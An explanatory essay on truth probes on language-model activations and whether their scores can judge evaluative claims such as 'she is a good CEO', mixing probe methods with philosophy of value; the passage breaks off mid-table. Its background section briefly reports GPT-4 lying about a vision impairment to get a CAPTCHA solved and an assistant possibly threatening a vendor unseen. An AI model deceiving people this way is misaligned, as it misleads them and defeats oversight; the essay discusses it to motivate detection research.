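# Can Truth Probes Judge Opinions? Applying Truth Directions to Claims Such as "She Is a Good CEO"

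## What a truth probe is and what it is trained on

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal state as it processes a sentence to score whether the sentence is true. Researchers train the probe on sentences known to be true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France", labeled true, and "The city of Baghdad is in China", labeled false. After training, the probe can score any sentence, including one very different from its training examples. Someone could enter "she is a good CEO", with a particular executive in mind, and get a score of 0.8.

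That person may have learned something about the executive, about how the model represents her, or about the tone of newspaper articles about her, but may also have learned very little. There seems to be no published test of truth probes on evaluations of named public figures, so an answer has to come from how probes work and from experiments on similar kinds of sentences.

People build these probes because a model's output can differ from what the model represents as true. Samuel Marks, who co-wrote one of the founding papers, gave two examples in an interview that Welsh published as *The Geometry of Truth*. Marks asked Claude, Anthropic's model, what to expect from a date with a Sagittarius, and got a paragraph of horoscope lore. He then asked whether any of it was true, and Claude replied that horoscopes aren't real. In the second example, from OpenAI's tests of GPT-4, the model told a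 hired worker that it had a vision impairment so that he would solve a CAPTCHA for it, just after writing in its private scratchpad that it should make up an excuse.

Marks's larger worry is supervision. Someone who sends an AI assistant to buy T-shirts sees the T-shirts and the price but doesn't know whether the assistant threatened the vendor. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) traces the problem to training. A model that imitates people will reproduce their mistakes, and a model that people reward for good-looking answers may make errors the raters can't detect. A probe would read the model's internal activations instead of relying on its output. More recent work uses probes more narrowly. *Believe It or Not* (2025) applies them to models that researchers deliberately fine-tuned on false facts, to test whether the models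 internally represent those facts as true.

### Activations, layers and the last token

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes an activation for every token, which is a vector, or list of numbers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) mainly uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. A ten-word sentence therefore produces hundreds of activations, and the usual probe takes one of them as input.

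Nearly everyone reads the vector at the last token. These models work from left to right, and the activation for a given token can draw only on that token and the ones before it, so the last position is the only one with access to the whole sentence. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, checked this with an experiment on the Llama 2 models. They gave the model two statements with TRUE or FALSE written after them, then "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". Next they ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", copied activations from the second run into the first, one position and one layer at a time, and measured how far each copy pushed the answer from FALSE towards TRUE. Copies over the city's name had an effect, as did copies at the very end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. So did copies over the last word of the statement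 and the full stop after it, and there Marks and Tegmark went looking for a representation of truth. They settled on the full stop, since activations over the last word sometimes group by the word itself, with everything that ends in "China" in one cluster, true or false. (In the largest of the three models the full stop played this role for sentences about cities but not for Spanish translations.)

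The choice of layer is less settled. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the layer where the gap between true and false statements is largest relative to the spread within each group. For Llama-3.1-8B, this is layer 12, counting from zero. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) finds that probe accuracy often peaks in the middle layers. Poulis and colleagues object to fixing any single layer, because accuracy peaks at different depths for different tasks. A sentence's truth score could therefore change depending on which layer the researcher picks.

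### Fitting a direction to labelled statements

The simplest probe is a subtraction. Take the activations for all the true training statements and average them, giving a vector μ⁺. Do the same for the false ones, giving μ⁻. The truth direction is the arrow from the second average to the first:

w = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The probe scores a new sentence with activation h by multiplying each number in h by the matching number in w and adding the products. This weighted sum, written w·h, measures how far along the arrow the sentence lies. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), then turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Researchers usually subtract the overall average of the training activations from h before computing the sum, so that a sentence halfway between the groups gets 0.5.

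A made-up example shows how a probe can output 0.8. Suppose activations had two numbers instead of thousands, and true statements averaged (2, 1) while false ones averaged (0, 1). Then w is the difference between the averages, (2, 0), and the midpoint is (1, 1). If a new sentence has activation (1.7, 4), subtracting the midpoint gives (0.7, 3). The weighted sum is 2 × 0.7 + 0 × 3 = 1.4, and σ(1.4) is about 0.80. The second number is far from anything in the training data, but it doesn't affect the result because its weight is 0.

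Logistic regression, the other common method, uses the same kind of score,

score = σ(w·h + b),

but finds the weights w and the offset b by adjusting them until the scores match the training labels as closely as possible. Marks and Tegmark point out a weakness. Suppose the activations also carry some feature unrelated to truth, and its direction is not at right angles to the truth direction. Logistic regression will then tilt w to cancel the interference. The tilt helps to sort the training data, and the resulting arrow no longer points along truth. A difference of means avoids the tilt in that situation. The two methods are closely related all the same: if both groups form bell-shaped clouds with the same spread Σ, logistic regression arrives at Σ⁻¹w, the difference of means with a correction for the spread.

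The choice of probe matters because two probes can agree on almost every sentence about cities and still use different directions. We can't tell from the city data which one to trust on a sentence about an executive.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns and colleagues proposed a way to find a truth direction without any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, starts from yes-no questions and writes each one out twice, once with the answer "Yes" (x⁺) and once with "No" (x⁻). The model processes both versions. The most obvious difference between the two activations is that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", so the method subtracts the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and likewise for "No". It then looks for weights that give each version a probability p of being true, and chooses them to make the following quantity small, averaged over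 the questions:

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term penalizes inconsistency, meaning two probabilities that don't add up to 1. A useless probe that answers 0.5 to everything would satisfy it, so the second term pushes one of the two probabilities toward zero. If a probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.1 to "No", the two terms add up to 0.01. They add up to 0.25 if it gives 0.5 to each, and to 1.45 if it contradicts itself by giving 0.9 to each.

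Burns and colleagues describe the second term as the law of excluded middle, the principle that every statement must be either true or false. This causes no problem for "Are cats mammals?", but the training objective also counts 0.5 as an error on questions where it might be the sensible answer.

Across ten datasets, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for logistic regression trained on labels. The models were those in use in 2022, so these figures are now of historical interest. The result for UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, was more striking. When Burns and colleagues placed a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of the model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy held steady, at 82.1% before and 83.8% after. This was early evidence that a model's activations can contain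 the correct answer even when its output is wrong.

The formula contains no term for truth, so any property that flips between the "Yes" version and the "No" version would satisfy it. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) states the hidden assumption that once the "Yes"/"No" difference is gone, the most prominent difference left is knowledge. That difference could be something else. Burns and colleagues note that the method only requires two mutually exclusive answers. In two of their ten datasets, the question is whether a review of a film or an Amazon product is positive or negative, so the label records what the reviewer felt, not whether the film or product was any good.

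### The statements that go in

Earlier collections of true and false sentences were messy. In Welsh's interview, Marks recalls finding "The earth avoids the sun" in one of them, and a sentence saying that footballs are spherical that was labeled false, presumably by someone thinking of American football. For his own sets, he threw out anything ambiguous and wanted sentences simple enough that the model would certainly have the answer. He gives Taiwan as an example of a place to avoid, because a sentence denying that a city is in Taiwan could be a claim about the city or about whether Taiwan is a country.

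For the city sentences, Marks and Tegmark used only cities with more than 500,000 inhabitants whose names were unique on the list, dropped city-states, and kept only countries on a list of widely recognised ones. They chose the countries for the false sentences in proportion to how often each country appears in the true ones, so that a sentence ending in "China" would be no more likely to be true than any other. Marks, who speaks Spanish, checked the translation sentences by hand and removed words with several good translations. The number comparisons use the numbers from fifty-one to ninety-nine, except multiples of ten.

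They also tested their probes on rougher material from other researchers. The table gives a sentence from most of the sets, with its label.

| Set | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|
| City locations | "The city of Baghdad is in China." | False |
| Spanish translations | "The Spanish word 'imaginar' means 'to imagine'." | True |
| Number comparisons | "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four." | False |
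| Claims about companies (rougher) | "Exxon Mobil engages in the provision of banking and financial services." | False |
| Common claims (rougher) | "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable." | True |
| Recall of facts (rougher) | "Olaus Rudbeck spoke the language Swedish." | True |

Other datasets contain city and translation sentences negated with "not", or pairs of city sentences joined by "and" or "or". For Llama-2-70B, the correlation between truth and the probability of the text is 0.85 in ordinary city sentences but −0.63 in negated ones, because after "The city of Paris is not in" the model still gives "France" a higher probability than any other country. A direction that separates true from false in both sets therefore can't simply be tracking probable text. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on non-factual text with likely or unlikely endings, and those probes did worse than chance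 on datasets where truth and probability diverge.

Even this careful filtering left in some disputed sentences. One of the paper's examples of a true sentence is "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine", which the Russian government, in control of the city since 2014, would deny. The rougher sets contain at least one sentence that is close to an evaluation. Marks quotes "opera was once magical entertainment for the elegant elite" and comments, "I guess that's true." The common-claims set originally had a third label, "neither", and a record of which sentences the human labellers disagreed about. Marks and Tegmark kept only sentences that the labellers had agreed were true or false. This is reasonable for a clean test, but it also removes most of the sentences that would resemble "she is a good CEO".

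### Evidence that the direction matters to the model

A probe can pick up a pattern that the model never uses. To test for this, Marks and Tegmark gave a model several Spanish translations, each labeled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a false one without a label. While the model processed this last statement, they added the truth direction to its activations, scaled to match the difference between the average false statement and the average true one. They also subtracted the direction from the activations for true statements. Their measure is 0 if the shift changes nothing, and 1 if the model labels the altered false statements TRUE as confidently as unaltered true ones.

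Llama-2-13B scored 0.85 going from false to true and 0.97 going from true to false with a difference-of-means direction computed from city sentences and their negations. The logistic regression direction from the same sentences scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although the two probes classify the Spanish sentences about equally well. The difference-of-means direction came from sentences about cities and also worked on sentences about Spanish words, so it evidently captures something more general than geography.

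It is harder to say how much more. The direction trained on likely and unlikely text, which is a poor guide to truth overall, still scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the same model. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because truth and probability are so strongly correlated (0.95) in the Spanish sentences, but they list the result among those they could not fully explain. The experiment shows that the model's answers depend on the direction, but it gives weaker evidence that the direction represents truth rather than something that accompanies truth in these sentences.

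### Accuracy on factual statements

Probes now do very well on material like their training data. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Bao and colleagues trained four kinds of probe on 70% of a set of statements about animals and tested them on the rest. All four reached 1.0 with Llama-3.1-8B. When the model's weights were replaced by random numbers, they fell to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the probes weren't creating the pattern themselves. *Social Priors* (2026) fits a direction once on Qwen3-32B and applies it unchanged inside 15 models in a study of fine-tuning. On 200 new statements, the AUROC ranges from 0.94 to 1.00, with a median of 0.96. Individual verdicts are less reliable than that figure suggests. When the threshold is set so that only 1% of false statements pass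 as true, the direction identifies half of the true ones.

To test whether wording alone could give the answers away, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers on the letters and words of the Marks and Tegmark sentences, without a language model. After training on number comparisons, these classifiers got 49% of the Spanish translations right, no better than guessing, while the published probes got 97%. But the wording-only classifiers scored 97% to 99% on new number comparisons from the same set, so a high probe score on that set is not evidence of anything inside the model. Garg's results support the claim that probes detect something beyond surface wording, at least where they carry over from one factual topic to another, which they don't always do.

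*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applies probes trained on plain sentences to sentences in a chat format. The probes still rank true sentences above false ones, with an AUROC of 0.92 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 in Qwen 3 8B. But the scores as a whole shift, so the study reports differences between scores rather than absolute values. A score of 0.8 for "she is a good CEO" therefore means more when compared with the score for "she is a bad CEO", or for the same sentence about somebody else.

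### What the probe builders count as a statement

The researchers who developed these methods were fairly open about their scope. Burns and colleagues take as input a question "with a well-defined answer" and leave cases without clear-cut answers to future work. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, define truth for their purposes as a property of simple, unambiguous propositions that someone can label true or false. Poulis and colleagues define it as agreement with the gold label, the answer recorded in the dataset. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) goes further by requiring a probe to give no verdict where truth is absent or undefined, which an ordinary two-way probe cannot do.

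Marks and Tegmark restrict "truth" to factuality, which excludes, among other things, the dishonest expression of opinion, such as "I like that plan". They also acknowledge that, because all their sentences are simple and uncontroversial, their experiments cannot separate "true" from "widely believed" or "believed by educated people". The location of Paris is both true and widely believed, so a probe that tracked general agreement would get every city right. But if the business press admires a chief executive and her own staff do not, the truth of "She is a good CEO" may differ from what is widely believed, and accuracy on cities would not show which one the probe follows.

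The company sentences are the closest in the training and test material to "she is a good CEO". One of them is "ArcelorMittal has headquarters in Luxembourg", which anyone can look up. A researcher who wanted to add "she is a good CEO" to the same file would have to label it true or false, and would first have to decide whether either label applies.

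## Whether "she is a good CEO" can be true or false

Anyone who labels "she is a good CEO" true or false takes a position in an old philosophical dispute about whether evaluations state facts. To compare the positions, suppose Helen Marsh has run a maker of commercial ovens for five years. In that time, its shareholders have earned 14% a year, including dividends, while shareholders in similar companies have earned 9%. But the share of employees who leave each year has risen from 12% to 31%, compared with 15% at similar companies.

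### The parts of the sentence

These figures are the factual record, and anyone with access to the accounts and personnel files can check them. A sentence such as "Shareholders earned 14% a year under Marsh" could go into a training file with the sentences about cities.

The record alone doesn't make her a good CEO. Somebody also has to choose a standard. An investor might call a CEO good if shareholders do better than they would at comparable companies, and Marsh passes by 5 percentage points. A union representative might want staff turnover no higher than at comparable companies, and she fails by 16. Most people would mix the two, and then the verdict depends on the mix. Give shareholder return a weight of w and staff retention a weight of 1 − w, and her overall score is

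5w − 16(1 − w) = 21w − 16.

This is above zero only if w exceeds 16/21, or about 0.76. Someone who puts 80% of the weight on returns will call Marsh a good CEO, and someone who puts 70% on them won't. The accounts don't determine w, and they don't support the formula's assumption that one point of return is worth one point of turnover.

A standard also needs a cut-off, which is vague in ordinary speech. Many investors would be unsure whether to say "good" for a lead of 0.3 points, though a lead of 5 points is comfortable. *Assessment Sensitivity* (MacFarlane, 2014) distinguishes the cut-off from the standard, using the example of "tasty". How tasty a food must be to count as tasty can vary between conversations, as it does with "tall", while the ranking from less to more tasty stays the same. A change of standard can change the ranking. Suppose Marsh has a rival, Peter Dunn, whose shareholders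 earned 8% a year and who loses 10% of his staff. Switching the standard from shareholder return to staff retention puts Dunn ahead of Marsh, which no change in the cut-off on shareholder return could do.

The sentence usually conveys approval as well. A shareholder who calls Marsh a good CEO is probably pleased with her. But a former employee could grant that she has been a good CEO for the investors in a tone that shows he disapproves of her.

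### Four reasons why there may be no answer

People sometimes say that "nobody can say" whether an executive is good. This could mean several things.

Perhaps nobody knows the relevant fact. If the company has lost its records for March 2022, "Exactly 40 people left in March 2022" is still either true or false, though no one will ever find out which.

People may also dispute a fact. Marsh's admirers attribute the returns to her closing factories, and her critics attribute them to a fall in the price of steel. It is hard to find out what caused the returns, but the question has an answer. In a simpler example from Kölbel's *Faultless Disagreement* (2003), two people who disagree about how many people are in a room assume that at least one of them has made an error and that it makes sense to look again.

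In a vague borderline case, by contrast, everyone may have all the facts. Investors know that the executive's lead is 0.3 points and agree to judge by returns, but the word "good" isn't precise enough to settle the matter. Sassoon's *Restricted Quantification over Tastes* applies a standard model of vagueness to words like "tasty", in which a sentence is true if it is true under every acceptable way of making the word precise. If any cut-off between 0 and 2 points is acceptable, Marsh, with a lead of 5 points, counts as good under all of them. An executive with a lead of 0.3 points counts as good under some and not under others, so the sentence "She is a good CEO" has a truth-value gap, meaning it is neither true nor false.

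Finally, there may be no fact that makes the claim true or false. The investor and the union representative could agree on every figure, every cause and every cut-off, and still give different verdicts because they judge by different standards. If nothing makes one standard the right one, more information won't resolve their disagreement.

The philosopher Crispin Wright has proposed grouping borderline cases and disputes about taste with unsolved problems such as Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. He suggests that in all of these we don't know what to say or how to find out. Kölbel objects that people have no difficulty deciding whether sardines are tasty. The investor and the union representative also have no difficulty deciding whether Marsh is a good CEO.

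A probe score of 0.5 would be compatible with all four situations. Some datasets include the label "neither", which would be wrong for the lost records and the price of steel.

### Good as a CEO

*Good and Evil* (Geach, 1956) begins by distinguishing predicative adjectives, such as "red", from attributive ones, such as "good" and "big". Two people can establish together that a distant object is a red car if one sees that it is red and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes sees that it is a car. They can't establish that it is a good car by separately finding that it is good and that it is a car. "Big" is similar, since a big flea is not a big animal. On Geach's account, "Marsh is a good CEO" doesn't split into "Marsh is a CEO" and "Marsh is good", and it doesn't imply that she is a good person.

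Geach nevertheless takes the sentence to be a description. Some of his contemporaries at Oxford thought that "good" serves mainly to commend. They pointed out that the features of a good knife are nothing like those of a good stomach, so only the commendation stays the same from one use to the next. Geach compares "good" to "the square of". Squaring 2 doubles it and squaring 3 triples it, so no single multiplier works for every number. But "the square of" isn't ambiguous, and every number has a definite square. In the same way, what "good" requires of a knife or a stomach depends on the noun. He adds that one can call a man a good burglar without commending him to anybody.

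An instrument's purpose sets the standard for whether it is good. Geach gives the example of a hygrometer, which measures humidity. Someone who doesn't know what hygrometers are for doesn't know what "a good hygrometer" means. If the purpose of a CEO is to make money for the owners, Marsh is a good one, whatever anyone feels about her, but if the job includes keeping the workforce together, she is doing part of it badly.

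The difficulty is that people disagree about what a CEO is for. Geach admits that getting from "man" to "good man" is much harder than getting from "hygrometer" to "good hygrometer", and a chief executive seems to fall somewhere in between. A defender could reply that once a board writes down what it expects of its CEO, the question has an answer for that company. But a union representative may think the board wrote down the wrong expectations.

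Critics have also found uses of "bad" that don't seem to depend on a noun. Someone can call a nuclear missile bad while agreeing that it works perfectly as a missile. Someone might also think that the head of a tobacco company is very good at her job and that the world would be better off if she weren't. Geach would ask in what respect the thing is bad. He writes that Caesar's murder was bad for a living organism but a good fate for a man who wanted people to worship him, and he thinks it senseless to ask whether it was simply a good or bad event. A critic of the tobacco executive might well think it makes sense to ask whether an event is simply good or bad.

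### The speaker's standard

Contextualists hold that the standard is an unspoken part of the claim. If John and Mary each say "I am a doctor", they use the same words to make different claims. On this view, the investor who says "Marsh is a good CEO" means that she is good judged by shareholder return. The union representative who says she is not a good CEO means judged by staff retention, so both are right.

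If contextualism is right, the two speakers no longer disagree. MacFarlane's *Relativism and Disagreement* describes this as the central objection that relativists raise against contextualism. Lasersohn's *Context Dependence, Disagreement, and Predicates of Personal Taste* (2005) illustrates it with an example. If John says "I'm a doctor" and Mary answers "No, I'm not a doctor", her "no" makes no sense, because she hasn't contradicted him. But "No, she isn't" is a sensible answer to the investor who says "She is a good CEO".

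A contextualist could reply that both speakers have a shared standard in mind. Lasersohn tests this reply with the example of a roller coaster. Suppose "fun" means fun for both John and Mary. If Mary says the ride isn't fun and John says it is, he is contradicting her about her own reaction, which she knows. If "fun" instead means fun for most people in some group, John could win the argument with a survey, which doesn't seem to be what they are arguing about. The reply works better for executives, since a board deciding whether to keep Marsh may well have an agreed list of targets.

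Barker (2013), in *Negotiating Taste*, gives the contextualist another way to explain the conflict. Disagreements about taste can be disagreements about the conversation itself, including which standards apply in it. The union representative's "No, she isn't" would then be an attempt to stop the meeting from judging Marsh by returns alone. This fits many arguments about executives, which often turn into arguments about what a CEO should be judged on. It is also unclear whether the rival theories do any better. Dreier (2009), in *Relativism (and Expressivism) and the Problem of Disagreement*, argues that they don't solve the problem of disagreement, although they are meant to.

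MacFarlane raises a further difficulty for contextualism, about how people take back earlier claims. As a child he told his mother that fish sticks were tasty. He now thinks he was wrong, and he wouldn't defend himself by saying he had only meant "tasty to me then". But for a contextualist that is roughly what he meant, and it was true. An analyst who praised Marsh in 2023 for her returns, and has since come to care more about staff retention, might say either "I was wrong about Marsh" or "She was good by the standard I was using". Both sound natural, so this objection counts less clearly against contextualism for executives than it does for food.

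### Truth relative to a judge

Relativists want the investor and the union representative to contradict each other without either of them being wrong. Kölbel calls this a faultless disagreement: one person believes p, another believes not-p, and neither has made a mistake. He finds it plausible that people disagree in this way about whether Matisse was a better artist than Picasso. But he also gives a short proof that such disagreements are impossible. It uses two principles:

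1. It is true that p if and only if p.
2. It is a mistake to believe a proposition that is not true.

Suppose that Marsh is a good CEO. Then, by the first principle, it isn't true that she is not a good CEO. The union representative therefore believes something untrue and, by the second principle, has made a mistake. If Marsh is not a good CEO, the investor has made a mistake by the same reasoning. Marsh either is a good CEO or isn't, so one of the two has made a mistake. The same argument applies to any disagreement.

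Kölbel avoids this conclusion by changing the second principle. He proposes that it is a mistake to believe something that is not true in one's own perspective, where a perspective is a function that assigns truth values to propositions. "Marsh is a good CEO" can be true in the investor's perspective and false in the union representative's, so the two can hold contradictory beliefs without either making a mistake. Faultless disagreement remains impossible on subjects like the number of chairs in a room, where the rules for forming beliefs require everyone to agree.

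Lasersohn reaches a similar position about "fun" and "tasty". If John says something is tasty and Mary says it isn't, she denies exactly the same content he asserts, and this content has a truth value only relative to a person. Lasersohn deliberately leaves open whether "good" works in the same way, so applying his theory to "she is a good CEO" requires a further argument.

In MacFarlane's version, a claim's truth depends on the standard of whoever is evaluating it. If the standard the analyst held when he spoke determines whether his 2023 praise was true, then it was true and remains so. For MacFarlane, it is true as assessed from 2023 but false as assessed from today, because the analyst's standard has changed. In his *Précis of Assessment Sensitivity*, he explains that his theory and contextualism typically allow the same assertions but differ over when people have to take them back. He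 also uses this difference to give relative truth the practical content that Wright (2016), in *Assessment-Sensitivity and the Manifestation Challenge*, presses relativists to provide.

If nobody is at fault, it is unclear why anyone should argue. *Disagreement, Relativism and Doxastic Revision* argues that ordinary disagreement sometimes makes it rational to revise a belief, while the relativist's faultless kind never does. Kölbel discusses a related worry from the philosopher Huw Price, that people who never took disagreement as a sign of error would have little reason to discuss anything and would lose the chance to learn from each other. Kölbel agrees that this would be bad as a general practice, but he thinks a sensible language has some subjects on which people must agree and others, such as the taste of sardines, on which they needn't. Marsh's performance is harder to put in either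 group. During their argument, the union representative might learn that half the people who left were on temporary contracts, and might then think better of her.

MacFarlane returned to the problem in *Baghramian and Coliva, Relativism* (2021), a reply to two critics. He agrees with them that the main problem is explaining how two people can really disagree when their standpoints are equally valid. They argue that he can account for real disagreement only by giving up equal validity, but he denies that he has to give it up.

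### Approval without a claim

In *Language, Truth and Logic*, Ayer denies that we have knowledge of values in addition to knowledge of facts. If I say "You acted wrongly in stealing that money", he argues, I state only that you stole the money. The rest expresses my disapproval, as a tone of horror would. Similarly, "Marsh is a good CEO" would state that she is a CEO and add something like applause. This view, called expressivism, differs from the view that the speaker is reporting approval, because a report can be true or false and applause can't. MacFarlane illustrates the difference between reporting and expressing with a weary guest who tells his host that he liked the food. The guest reports a liking without expressing it, while someone who smacks his lips does the opposite.

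The best-known objection is the Frege–Geach problem, which takes its name from the logician Gottlob Frege and from Geach. Consider this argument:

- If Marsh is a good CEO, the board will renew her contract.
- Marsh is a good CEO.
- So the board will renew her contract.

Someone can assert the first line without approving of Marsh, so the words "Marsh is a good CEO" don't express approval there. According to Ayer, they do express approval in the second line. But the conclusion plainly follows from the two lines, and it wouldn't if the words changed their meaning between them. Questions raise the same difficulty, since a person who asks "Is Marsh a good CEO?" isn't expressing approval.

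Later expressivists have tried to answer this. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2012) describes Simon Blackburn's programme, quasi-realism, as an attempt to explain everything about moral talk that looks factual without assuming moral facts. One strategy, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embedding Problem Response Strategies*, is a logic of attitudes. On this approach, someone who says "If Marsh is a good CEO, so was her predecessor" disapproves of admiring Marsh without admiring her predecessor. Anyone who shares that disapproval and admires Marsh but does not admire her predecessor has clashing attitudes. Critics question whether such a clash amounts to a logical contradiction.

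Allan Gibbard, another expressivist, evaluates sentences at pairs of a possible world and a system of norms. "Marsh is a good CEO" holds when Marsh's actual record is paired with norms that put returns first, but not when it is paired with norms that put retention first. Words like "if" and "not" then work in the usual way on sets of pairs. This is close to the formal framework relativists use, and MacFarlane asks what real difference remains between the two views once expressivists adopt it.

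Kölbel thinks that expressivists can't account for faultless disagreement either. If evaluations have no logical relations, as on Ayer's version, there is no disagreement. If Blackburn gives them a logic, the proof against faultless disagreement applies again, because it doesn't need the word "true", only the principle that if not-p, it is a mistake to believe p.

Geach's example of the good burglar is also a problem for applying Ayer's account to jobs. People often call someone good at a job without approving of the person or the job, and they can be wrong about whether the person is good at it.

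### Realism and error theory

A realist thinks that Marsh either is a good CEO or is not, regardless of anyone's preferences, and that either the investor or the union representative is wrong. Kölbel objects that this ignores an obvious difference between disputes about sardines and disputes about how many people are in a room.

Some realists soften the position. In *Alethic Pluralism, Deflationism, and Faultless Disagreement*, Wright distinguishes the fault of forming a belief badly from the fault of holding an untrue one. A realist can accept that both of our disputants formed their beliefs well, but must still hold that at least one of the beliefs is untrue. Davis, in *Faultless disagreement, cognitive command, and epistemic peers*, calls this view divergentism and thinks it has advantages over relativism. Schafer (2011), in *Faultless Disagreement and Aesthetic Realism*, also argues that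 faultless disagreement about matters of taste is compatible with realism. Kölbel finds the softened view puzzling, and asks how one of two people who have all the evidence and reason perfectly can end up with a false belief.

MacFarlane argues against realism about "tasty" from how people use the word. They call a food tasty if they like it, and they don't hesitate when others disagree. If tastiness were an objective property, this would be remarkably arrogant. It would also be reasonable to say "I've never been able to stand the taste of durian. Might it be tasty?", but that question sounds bizarre.

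The argument is much weaker for executives. "I've never been able to stand Marsh. Might she be a good CEO?" is an ordinary question. To answer it, people consult her record, listen to analysts who have never met her, and lose some confidence when well-informed people disagree. Judged by how people use it, "good CEO" is more objective than "tasty", although we can't tell from this which standard is right.

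Error theorists agree with realists that evaluations are meant to state facts, but deny that there are any such facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* contrasts error theorists, who take moral statements to be false, with expressivists, who deny that the statements are true or false in any substantial sense. If error theory is right, "Marsh is a good CEO" is false, and so is every other claim that someone is a good CEO. This implies that ordinary speakers are very often wrong. An error theorist might answer that astrologers have also made unfounded claims for centuries. She could also accept that Marsh is good by the shareholders' standard, and reject only the further claim that everyone ought to judge by it.

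*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of 817 questions that test whether language models repeat popular falsehoods, has a labelling rule with a similar effect. It counts a claim as false if the claim is true only according to a belief system or tradition, as with "Libras have friendly personalities". The rule works well for astrology, because evidence about Libras can refute the claim. But if labellers treated a standard for CEOs as a belief system, they would label "Marsh is a good CEO" false because it is true only by the investors' standard, and "Marsh is not a good CEO" false because it is true only by the union's. A sentence and its negation would then get the same label, contrary to the assumption behind contrast-consistent search. TruthfulQA mostly avoids this problem by concentrating on factual claims. It also counts "No comment" as truthful, because that answer asserts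 nothing false.

### What the word "true" adds

Deflationists about truth think that much of this discussion assumes "true" means more than it does. For them, "It is true that Marsh is a good CEO" merely repeats "Marsh is a good CEO". Kölbel's first principle expresses this idea, and he cites Paul Horwich, a leading defender, for the claim that the meaning of "true" consists in our inclination to accept instances of that principle. Anyone who is prepared to call Marsh a good CEO should therefore be prepared to call the sentence true. Even an expressivist could say "That's true" to express the same approval.

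One might object that this makes truth too easy to attain, since it treats claims about Marsh's merits like claims about the location of Paris. A deflationist can reply that the two kinds of claim differ in something other than truth. Kölbel's own theory, for example, keeps the first principle and changes the rule about what counts as a mistake.

Truth-value gaps are more awkward. Suppose the sentence about Marsh is neither true nor false. Then it isn't true that she is a good CEO, so by the first principle she is not a good CEO. But it also isn't true that she is not a good CEO, so by the same principle it is not the case that she is not one. These conclusions contradict each other. So anyone who uses the label "neither" has to give up the principle for some sentences, as Ayer's followers might, or understand "neither" in a weaker way.

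Deflationism is also little help in labelling training data. The investor would write "true", the union representative would write "false", and both would be using the words correctly.

### What a correct probe should return

The theories disagree much less when the sentence specifies a standard. Realists, contextualists and relativists all count "Marsh is a good CEO, judged only by whether shareholders did better than at comparable companies" as true. Expressivists and error theorists can accept it as a remark about returns. A researcher who wanted ground truth for evaluative claims could start with sentences like this. But a probe that classified these sentences correctly could still misclassify "Marsh is a good CEO", for which the theories require different outputs.

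| View | Correct output for "Marsh is a good CEO" |
|---|---|
| "Good" is relative to a role | True or false, once it is clear what a CEO is for |
| Contextualism | A value relative to the speaker's standard: true for the investor, false for the union representative, undetermined if no context supplies a standard |
| Relativism | A value relative to a judge's standard; on MacFarlane's version, the judge is whoever assesses the claim |
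| Expressivism, Ayer's version | "Neither"; a score could at most report the model's attitude, if it has one |
| Expressivism, later versions | A report of the model's attitude, which people who share the attitude may call "true" |
| Realism | True or false, and the same for everyone, even if nobody can find out which |
| Error theory | False, as for every other CEO |
| Deflationism | True if Marsh is a good CEO and false if she is not, with no further guidance on which |
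| Vagueness, on the gap model | True on the investors' standard, where her lead is clear; "neither" for an executive with a lead of 0.3 points |

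## What a true/false probe returns for a sentence outside its training

Under some of the theories, the correct output for "Marsh is a good CEO" is "neither" or a value relative to somebody's standard. An ordinary linear probe can't return either. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. Every text a model can process produces activations, so every text gets a score, including "What time is the meeting?" and "Close the door", which are neither true nor false. A score of 0.77 for "Marsh is a good CEO" is therefore no evidence that the sentence has a truth value.

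Probes score even sentences that contain a nonsense word. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2025) applied contrast-consistent search to pairs of harmful and harmless claims, many of them about social groups. As a control, it replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" throughout one of its datasets. The altered sentences make no definite claim, but the method still assigned them numbers between 0 and 1.

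### How approval can produce a verdict

Suppose that an activation has only two numbers. The first is positive for true sentences, negative for false ones, and 0 if the model represents nothing about the sentence's truth. The second is positive if the sentence presents something as good and negative if it presents something as bad. Suppose also that the true training sentences average (0.5, 0.3) and the false ones average (−0.5, −0.3), perhaps because a few of the false ones happen to be unflattering. The difference between the averages is (1.0, 0.6) and the midpoint is (0, 0), so the probe computes

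score = σ(1.0 × truth + 0.6 × approval).

The probe gives the average true training sentence 0.66 and the average false one 0.34, so both fall on the correct side of 0.5. A researcher who tested the probe only on similar sentences would have little reason to worry about the 0.6.

The table uses made-up activations to show what this probe returns for four sentences about Marsh. Her company did lose 31% of its staff in a year, and her shareholders did not earn 40%.

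| Sentence | Activation | Weighted sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Marsh is a good CEO." | (0, 2) | 1.2 | 0.77 |
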